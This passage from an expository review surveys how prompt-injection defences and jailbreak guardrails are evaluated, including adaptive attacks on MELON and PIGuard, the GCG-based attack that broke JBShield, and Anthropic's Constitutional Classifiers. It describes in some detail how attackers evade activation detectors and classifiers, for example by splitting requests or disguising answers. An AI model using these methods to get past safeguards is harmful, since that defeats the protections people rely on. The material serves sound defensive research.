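The results for MELON show how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker did not know that MELON was in use. Once the attacker had MELON's paper and code, it found texts that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The 1% success rate of ordinary attacks, before the jump to more than 95%, may be partly due to the model rather than the defence. It matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Judging what each defence contributed requires results without any defence. The table gives these for two models on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test of agents that handle messages, travel and office work. The static attack is a single fixed template. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so the table omits that column. The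 last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
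| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Static attacks never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so every defence would have earned a perfect static score. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, shows the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on the undefended model, so any defence added to that model would look excellent.

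Some defences reduced the success rate even under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences made the models no more robust, which fits the Gemini results. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting reduced the rate from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 of 80 scenarios. The effect may be real, but the team ran the search only once per scenario and says that results vary a lot between runs.

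PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still resist attacks best at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate.

They also caution against using their figures to rank the defences, because they used different tests for different defences and picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They aimed to check whether the developers' original claims held up, and one successful attack is enough to show that a claim does not.

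The twelve also leave out an important kind of defence, in which an agent settles on its tool calls before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because planted text could not change the plan in most of their scenarios, though they note that such defences suit only some tasks. *AutoDojo* includes one of them, CaMeL, and explains that rewording an injection can't bypass it as long as its rules are correct. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference between defences when an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It is harder for ordinary code to judge whether an answer would help someone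 build a weapon than to search it for a known secret.

### People compared with search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in all 29.

This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the program attempted once. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two people did worse than the program. A large group found attacks that the program missed, but the results don't show that a typical expert would do better.

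The share of individual submissions that succeeded is even harder to interpret. It was higher with Spotlighting than without on four of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without. But people put different amounts of effort into different challenges, and because the shortest successful text won a prize, they had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of an attack that already worked. The higher shares therefore probably don't mean that Spotlighting made the models easier to attack.

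### Attackers with less time and feedback

Many real attackers lack some of these advantages. Someone who plants text on a web page may never find out whether an agent read it, and a company can suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same limited number of queries, citing the cost of access and the risk of detection.

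The feedback an attacker gets can matter as much as the number of queries. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search program received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, but an ordinary user would usually see only a refusal. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that, in tests on seven models, the number of queries an attacker needed was almost inversely proportional to the information each response revealed about success, so an attacker with half the information would need about twice as many queries. But hiding the score may not help much if anyone can download the filter, because an attacker can run a private copy and read the scores there.

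Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider how much effort an attacker needs. They accept that a defence can rely, as encryption does, on the amount of computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is more than current technology can provide.

Their results also suggest that limiting queries would not by itself have stopped most of the attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the search first succeeded was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any combination was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. The program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, and an attacker with less feedback would probably need more queries.

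The team still sees a use for filters, which are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. But a single success rate at a large budget doesn't show how much effort a filter adds for an attacker. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing models' robustness, records an attack's queries, running time and computing operations. It also separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of sampling answers until one is harmful. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by how much computation an attacker uses, but it tests only general-purpose attacks, so an attacker who studied a particular defence might need less computation.

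### Differences between adaptive attackers

Two tests can both use adaptive attacks and still give very different results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averages the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, this average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues found on most models. The models and attacks differ, so neither set of results disproves the other, but a developer who used only the weaker attacker would think much better of these defences.

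An adaptive attack can do worse than a fixed one, as *AutoDojo*'s did against some of the weaker defences. Testers therefore need to run both and report the more successful one.

Attackers have also had to improve as models became more resistant. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static injections had stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those were existing attacks reused on new models, so the success rate doesn't measure how well the same people would do if they wrote new attacks.

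The team, from Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker made up of several teams of AI agents that search in parallel and share notes and their best results. Its goal in each of 100 scenarios was to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. A model misled by planted text may still refuse a dangerous action because it recognises the danger, and using harmless goals keeps such refusals out of the measurement. The agents found working injections, including against models that had seemed robust on public tests, and more capable attacking models did better. The team switched off Gemini's external protections for these tests, so the results apply to the models themselves and not to the guardrails around them.

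These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Language models can now revise their attacks based on a description of the defence and how it responds. People still did some of the work in 2025. Nasr and colleagues wrote different scoring rules for different defences, and they checked the successful attacks by hand because their attacker had earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

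### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

*JBShield* (2025) describes a defence that its developers did test with adaptive attacks. JBShield checks the target model's activations for two patterns, one typical of harmful requests and the other of a known kind of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both patterns are strong enough. The developers tried three attacks designed to weaken the first pattern and strengthen the second. On Llama-3-8B, none succeeded on any of 50 prompts.

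Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the same model with full access to both the model and the defence. They adapted GCG, a published method that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to a request. When they optimised the string only to suppress the model's refusals, at most 6.1% of attempts succeeded. When they optimised it only to weaken the harmful pattern, 50% succeeded. Optimising for both raised the highest success rate to 53.4%. The jailbreak pattern remained strong in all of these prompts, but JBShield let them through because the harmful pattern had fallen below its threshold. Recalibrating JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each type of prompt left the success rate between 44% and 64%.

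The percentages leave out prompts for which the program failed to produce a candidate string. The combined attack produced candidates for 88 of 100 prompts and succeeded on 53.4% of those, or 47 prompts. The simpler attack, which only weakened the harmful pattern, produced candidates for 94 and succeeded on 50% of those, also 47 prompts. These results don't show that also suppressing refusals improved the attack, although either attack is enough to refute the 0%.

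It is unclear why the original test didn't reveal this weakness, since its attack was also meant to weaken the harmful pattern. Derya and Sunar say the JBShield paper doesn't describe the formula behind that attack in detail, and they found no public code for it.

They then built a replacement called RTV. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that is closely linked to refusal. RTV measures how well a prompt's activations line up with this direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers resemble neither those of ordinary harmless prompts nor those of plain harmful requests. It lets plain harmful requests through, so the model still has to refuse them.

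RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, with its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. But that attack was designed against JBShield, so Derya and Sunar built two new ones with full knowledge of RTV. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts, a sample small enough that its true success rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

Derya and Sunar attribute the improvement to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. Suppressing refusal moves the activations away from the pattern of a harmless prompt, but evading RTV requires the activations to stay close to that pattern. The attacks usually overcame the model's refusals but rarely evaded RTV, which fits this explanation.

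They also report that attacking RTV took 13 times as much computation as attacking JBShield, based on averages of 514.5 and 39.6 rounds of optimisation. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the RTV average includes prompts that failed and the JBShield average apparently does not. Each prompt had a limit of 600 rounds, and 12 of the 100 prompts used against JBShield produced no candidate. If those 12 ran to the limit, they alone would contribute 72 rounds to the average, which is more than the reported 39.6. Including them at 600 rounds each gives an average of about 107 and a ratio of about five.

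The 7% is not an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed against RTV either. RTV caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, a published attack that writes natural-sounding prompts and was not designed to beat RTV. Some of the prompts it missed may not have produced harmful answers. RTV also caught only 72% of prompts from AutoDAN, another published attack, though it caught all or nearly all prompts from six of the nine standard attacks in the test.

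The results also depend on the detection threshold. When it was set for a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 5%, RTV caught 81% of the prompts from the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar don't report how the new attacks would perform at that setting.

The retest shows that RTV withstands two specific attacks on Llama-3-8B much better than JBShield withstood the attacks on it. But Derya and Sunar tested their own defence, as the developers of JBShield had, and they stopped each attempt after 600 rounds. They also didn't test attackers who can directly alter the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which is stronger access than typing a prompt. Other researchers have used such access to beat similar detectors, and Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand these attacks.

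## Guardrails compared with one another and with simpler alternatives

Adaptive attacks show whether someone can break a guardrail. A developer also has to choose between guardrails, and may find that a simpler measure works just as well or that the target model hardly needs a guardrail. To compare these options, the developer has to test them all under the same conditions.

### The SoK study

Wang and colleagues wrote their SoK (short for "systematization of knowledge") because the field had no common way to classify or test guardrails. Their taxonomy has six dimensions:

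- when the guardrail acts: before, during or after the target model's processing
- how it decides: by rules, with a small classifier or with a language model
- how much text it judges at once, from single tokens to whole conversations
- whether it stays fixed or adjusts to what it sees
- whether it needs access to the target model's internals
- whether people can understand its decisions

The access a guardrail needs can rule it out before any testing. GradSafe, for example, examines gradients inside a model, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it on that model.

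The study ran nine attacks against target models that included Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the older Vicuna. Some attacks were hand-written jailbreaks collected online, and others were strings that a program had optimised. The rest disguised or translated the request, spread it over several messages, or revised the prompt after each failure. Besides the two attack measures described earlier, Wang and colleagues measured each guardrail's overhead, such as added delay, and how it treated harmless requests.

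The choice of target model affected the attack success rate far more than adding Llama Guard to Llama-3 did. Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded about 62% of the time on Vicuna and 23.7% of the time on Llama-3. (The study prints an average of 64.9% for Vicuna, but the individual results average 62.3%.) Llama Guard lowered the rate on Llama-3 by one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues compared the guardrails on five measures. PromptGuard beat GradSafe on all five, so on those results there is no reason to choose GradSafe over PromptGuard. None of the other guardrails lost to the same rival on all five measures, so choosing among them involves trade-offs.

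That test is easy to pass, however. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail called QGuard, which stopped every attack in six sets but also blocked nearly all harmless requests. No rival can beat QGuard at stopping attacks, so it would pass even though it is useless in practice. A developer would do better to set limits on false positives and delay, and then compare only the guardrails that meet them.

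### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Developers can't simply combine results from different papers. In the SoK, PromptGuard let through 99.5% of prompts from ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several messages. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with the same attack and target model, it let through none. The two teams may have used different versions of PromptGuard or different thresholds, or shown it different parts of each conversation.

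A fair comparison keeps at least five things the same for every guardrail:

- **The target model.** An attack that Llama-3 refuses may work on Vicuna, which leaves a guardrail more to do.
- **The attacks.** Without a guardrail, the average success rate on Llama-3 was 10% over the six attacks in Zhang and colleagues' main test, compared with 23.7% over the SoK's nine. In the first test, even a perfect guardrail could lower the rate by only 10 points.
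- **The judge.** A stricter definition of a harmful answer lowers every success rate.
- **The hardware and software.** Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of 10.28 seconds for PromptGuard and 3.23 for GradSafe. PromptGuard therefore no longer beat GradSafe on every measure, as it had in the SoK.
- **The false-positive rate.** A guardrail can catch more attacks just by blocking more of everything.

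Even under equal conditions, the share of attacks that a guardrail lets through can be misleading when comparing guardrails that check prompts with guardrails that check answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard let through 39% of attacks when it checked prompts and 94% when it checked answers, yet the attacks produced a harmful answer about equally often, at 6.3% and 6.4%. Llama-3, the model being guarded, had already refused most of the requests, so few of its answers needed blocking. The share of attacks that end in a harmful answer is the better measure for this comparison.

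Memory use raises a similar problem. SelfGrader, the guardrail that Zhang and colleagues propose, added 640 megabytes, compared with about 22,000 for Llama Guard. By default, SelfGrader uses the target model to grade prompts, while Llama Guard is a separate model. A company that runs its own model saves this memory, but a company that can't read the target model's token scores would need to run a second model for SelfGrader too.

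### Setting guardrails to the same false-positive rate

Most guardrails give each prompt a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a tester runs two guardrails, A and B, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, first at their developers' thresholds and then at matched ones.

| Thresholds | Harmful caught by A | Harmless blocked by A | Harmful caught by B | Harmless blocked by B |
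|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own | 900 | 80 | 820 | 10 |
| Both set to 1% false positives | 640 | 10 | 820 | 10 |
| Both set to 8% false positives | 900 | 80 | 870 | 80 |

At the developers' thresholds, guardrail A catches 90% of harmful prompts and guardrail B catches 82%, but A blocks 80 harmless prompts and B blocks only 10. To compare them at the same number of blocked harmless prompts, the tester sorts A's scores for the harmless prompts and moves A's threshold to just below the tenth highest. A then blocks 70 fewer harmless prompts, but it also misses another 260 of the 1,000 harmful ones, because their scores fall between the old threshold and the new one. Its catch rate drops to 64%, 18 points below B's.

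At a false positive rate of 8%, A performs better again. Neither guardrail is therefore better in general, and the tester should compare them at a false positive rate the product could tolerate.

The same problem can arise when developers change one guardrail. SelfGrader combines a score for how malicious a prompt seems with a score for how harmless it seems. When Zhang and colleagues removed the harmlessness score, the share of attacks let through fell from 2.5% to 1.2%. The change would look like an improvement from the attack results alone, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 29.3%.

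Some guardrails are hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It gave 99.8% of cases a score at one extreme or the other, so moving the threshold had little useful effect. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guardrail caught about a tenth as many harmful cases as it did without that limit.

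A threshold's false-positive rate can also change when the traffic changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports on a guardrail that uses text similarity to check AI agents' replies. The threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases for either of two models, so the false-positive rate on similar cases would probably be below about 1.6%. On 192 new harmless cases with different requests and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Testers therefore need to measure the false-positive rate on the harmless cases used in the comparison, even if they have already matched thresholds on other data.

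### Alternatives that a new guardrail should face

A new guardrail may beat an older one and still be a poor choice, because both may do worse than something simpler. A full comparison includes five alternatives:

- **No guardrail.** This shows how many attacks the target model already refuses.
- **A keyword filter or small classifier.** These are cheap to run, so a large guard model has to catch more attacks, or raise fewer false alarms, to justify its cost.
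- **A general language model with a prompt that asks it to classify.** This needs no special training, and the developer can change the policy by editing the prompt.
- **Better refusal training.** Researchers have trained models against attacks directly. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, write that major developers are not publicly known to have adopted such methods, perhaps because they are complicated and can make models refuse too much.
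- **A design that limits what untrusted text can trigger.** CaMeL, described above, is one example, and fixed rules on an agent's actions are another.

The last two alternatives don't label prompts as safe or unsafe, so they have no detection rate. Testers have to compare whole systems by how often attacks cause harm, how many ordinary tasks still succeed, and how much each system costs to run.

### Small classifiers and unfamiliar attacks

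In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues compared 15 defences, including four simple classifiers they trained themselves. One was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used only the words and punctuation in a prompt. The other three were adapted from the small language models BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2.

The team tested the defences on 11,387 prompts from the same collections as the classifiers' training data, after removing duplicates. It then tested them on 10,703 prompts, including 376 attacks, from other collections. The table gives results for the four simple classifiers and four other defences. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision, detection rates and prompt counts.

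| Defence | Attacks caught, familiar collections | Harmless blocked, familiar collections | Attacks caught, other collections | Harmless blocked, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% | 0.1% | 39.6% | 0.02% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 0.5% | 74.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Protect AI | 21.7% | 0.6% | 55.1% | 1.5% |
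| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 74.5% | 15.0% | 55.9% | 19.2% |

All four simple classifiers caught fewer attacks in the other collections, and the random forest dropped the most, by 22 points. The GPT-2 classifier still caught more of these attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts than Llama Guard 2, Protect AI or SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses them, which can take up to ten extra runs of a large model. The three small language models each needed about half a gigabyte of memory or less.

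DeBERTa and Granite Guardian are harder to rank. In the other collections, Granite Guardian caught about 13 more attacks than DeBERTa but blocked roughly 240 more harmless prompts. Since Zizzo and colleagues used only Granite Guardian's yes-or-no verdicts, their results don't show which model would catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

DeBERTa's false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.9% between the two tests. The random forest wrongly blocked only about two of the 10,327 harmless prompts. It misses too many attacks to work alone, but it could be a useful first check because it needs almost no compute and rarely blocks legitimate users.

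Most of these differences would not have shown up in overall accuracy. In the other collections, 96.5% of prompts were harmless, so a filter that allowed every prompt would have been 96.5% accurate, slightly better than Llama Guard 2's 96.1%.

The other collections didn't necessarily contain new kinds of attack. They included well-known role-play jailbreaks, and the training data contained a large public set of jailbreaks shared online. The distinction between the two groups also applies only to the four classifiers the team trained, because the other defences' developers may have trained on either group.

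Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations for the strong results of small classifiers. The public collections may represent real attacks well enough, in which case small classifiers protect well with much less compute. Alternatively, larger defences may handle new attacks better, but the collections aren't varied enough to show it. Young found that guard models did much worse on newly written prompts, which makes the first explanation less plausible. But he tested no small classifiers of this kind, so his study can't show whether larger defences would have had an advantage.

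### A general model prompted to classify

McKenzie and colleagues compared purpose-built guard models with general models given only instructions and two examples. Each checked the prompts to and answers from the same target model, Qwen3-14B. They set the thresholds so that every system refused 15% of harmless requests.

They used three published attacks on two sets of requests. PAP rephrases a request persuasively, ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside another task, and Best-of-N makes many random changes to the text. StrongREJECT covers a broad range of harms, while ClearHarm contains only requests whose answers could help cause severe harm. A request counted as a success for the attacker if any of the repeated tries worked. An earlier version, *STACK* (2025), gives these success rates:

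| Attack and request set | No guardrail | Gemma 2, prompted | Qwen3, prompted | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, StrongREJECT | 65% | 12% | 33% | 24% | 57% | 41% |
| ReNeLLM, StrongREJECT | 76% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Best-of-N, StrongREJECT | 25% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| PAP, ClearHarm | 99% | 0% | 1% | 13% | 84% | 64% |
| ReNeLLM, ClearHarm | 100% | 0% | 9% | 1% | 28% | 100% |
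| Best-of-N, ClearHarm | 62% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

The prompted Gemma 2 matched or beat every guard model in all six tests. One of those models was ShieldGemma, which Google built by further training a version of Gemma 2 as a guard, so in this test the extra training was less useful than a good prompt.

But prompting a general model does not always work better. The prompted Qwen3 did worse than every purpose-built guard model in two of the six tests, so the result depends on the general model and probably on the wording of the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues told their classifiers to ignore any context or stated intention and judge only whether the information was dangerous. PAP works by supplying persuasive reasons, so this instruction may explain part of the large advantage on the PAP tests.

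Two choices in the test also limit how well its results apply to real products. The test used a refusal rate of 15%, which the team considers too high for most applications, and the ranking could change at 1%. The team also left the user's request blank when checking answers, although some guard models were designed to receive both.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested five commercial guard products and found that capable general models with a very simple prompt consistently did better. However, a capable general model usually costs more per check than a small classifier, so comparing detection alone favours the general model.

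*BELLS-O* (2026) extends the comparison to 33 systems from 17 developers. It gives every general model the same prompt and each guard model text in the format its developer intended. The shared prompt stops testers from favouring one general model with better instructions, although its wording may still suit some models more than others.

### Six guardrails for household robots

When a guardrail protects a robot, testers can check both what the model wrote and whether the robot did something harmful. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the SoK, tested six guardrails in a simulated home. It tested one guardrail at a time, with the same simulator and agent.

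A language model planned the agent's actions, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2. Five attacks modified 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and the team also used 300 harmless household tasks. The guardrails acted at different points:

- Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, two trained guard models, can check either the instruction or the finished plan, with or without an image from the robot's camera.
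- MADRA has several AI agents debate the instruction.
- RoboGuard checks the plan against safety rules and can ask for a new one.
- AgentSpec checks each action against fixed rules just before the robot carries it out.
- RoboSafe also checks each action, but uses a language model to reason about it.

The table shows results for the DeepSeek agent. The two guard models checked only the instruction text. Running time is relative to the same agent without a guardrail.

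| Guardrail | Attacks let through | Attacks that caused harm | Harmless tasks blocked | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | – | 1 |
| Llama Guard | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% | 0.91–2.22 |
| EMBGuard | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 0.91–2.22 |
| MADRA | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 4.70 |
| RoboGuard | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 15.05 |
| AgentSpec | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% | slightly above 1 |
| RoboSafe | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 20.40 |

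RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but it was the slowest and blocked three-quarters of the harmless tasks. With GPT-4o, it reduced the share of attacks that caused harm from 47.7% to 5.8%, but it blocked 91% of harmless tasks, and the agent completed only 11.3% of them, down from 64.8%. At the other extreme, AgentSpec left the agent almost as useful as before, with 63.8% of tasks completed, but 35.6% of attacks still caused harm.

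With DeepSeek, RoboSafe barely distinguished attacks from harmless tasks, intervening in 77.5% of attacks and 74.9% of harmless tasks. A filter that refused 75% of all instructions at random would have left about 10% of attacks causing harm, fewer than RoboSafe's 15.1%. Wang and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between security, usability and speed, which is too generous to RoboSafe. Llama Guard intervened in 59.7% of attacks and only 2.7% of harmless tasks.

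RoboGuard let through 92.7% of attacks, yet harm fell by 18 percentage points. The team credits its ability to ask for a new plan. But they count an attack as let through only if the guardrail never intervenes, so interventions in the other 7.3% of attacks could explain at most 7.3 points of that drop. The benchmark may have counted some replanned tasks as let through, or the agent's behaviour may have varied between runs.

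Total running time can also mislead, because a blocked task ends early. When Llama Guard checked plans instead of instructions, the DeepSeek agent took 0.91 times as long on harmless tasks as it did without a guardrail, but Llama Guard wrongly blocked 18.4% of those tasks. Measuring the guardrail's own processing time avoids this problem. With GPT-4o as the agent, that time was effectively zero per task for AgentSpec, under a second for the two guard models, and 22.8 seconds for RoboSafe.

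Adding the camera image made both guard models miss more attacks. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that got past Llama Guard's check of the plan rose from 44.4% to 66.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenes make the warning signs in the text less noticeable. But the false-positive rate also fell, from 21.7% to 11.7%. The image may have made Llama Guard worse at telling dangerous plans from safe ones, or only less likely to block any plan. Comparing Llama Guard with and without the image at the same false-positive rate would help separate these explanations.

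## How Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has compared successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a guardrail it runs on its own products to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It measured the guardrail's strength mainly by red teaming, in which people with permission attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### The first generation

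Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permitted explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the team translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety. They used these examples to train an input classifier, and an output classifier that could stop an answer partway.

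The team was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so someone without training would need reliable, detailed answers to most of their questions.

Anthropic looked for such attacks through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. But this version of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as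 a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and required 23.7% more compute. They tested it only with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The human red-teaming result therefore comes from the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, 339 people got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their attacks to be universal.

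### A classifier that reads the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues looked for further ways around the two classifiers and found two kinds of attack that worked. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two lower scores worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

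Their solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message, then checks the answer in batches of tokens alongside that message. The team set this design and the older one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and had people attack both. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, so the rate per attempt fell by more than half. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute.

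The exchange classifier may have done better partly because it was larger, not only because it saw the question. It used Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older design checked answers with a small model. The larger model is also why it needed more compute. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers stop more attacks. Testing an output classifier built from Haiku 3.5 that could not see the question would show how much of the gain came from size alone.

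### The two-stage cascade

To reduce compute, the team put a lighter exchange classifier in front of a stronger one. The lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the stronger one.

If running the stronger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the light one takes about 1/3. The cascade runs the light classifier on all traffic and the stronger one on about a tenth of it, so it should take about 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43 units. Measured compute fell further, to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's, partly because the team had also moved to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made its software more efficient. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold, so the cascade itself accounts for a further factor of roughly two.

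Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on this version, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

### Adding a probe

The light classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute (0.33 out of 0.43), so the team replaced it with a linear probe on the target model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open model Gemma 3. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

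Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an answer that the model is still writing. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z, and weighted the training error at each position t by

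w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can score the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single flag can end an answer.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red teaming, the probe did almost as well as the separate classifier built from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes. The team chose the best weights for the average using the test data, which normally makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

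Two teams elsewhere have reached similar conclusions about related designs, though neither tested Anthropic's system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complement separate classifiers in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but that both struggle with unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for a large language model reading the text. The language models they tested did better than the probe on short, isolated requests when false positives had to stay low.

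In Anthropic's final version, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the system combines their scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Since the probe adds almost no computation, the total is about 0.055 on the scale above, an eighth of the cascade's 0.43. That matches the reduction the team reports and means the final version uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

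The table compares the four versions. The computing column shows how much computation each guardrail itself uses, as a percentage of what the older design uses, not of what the target model uses.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
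| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

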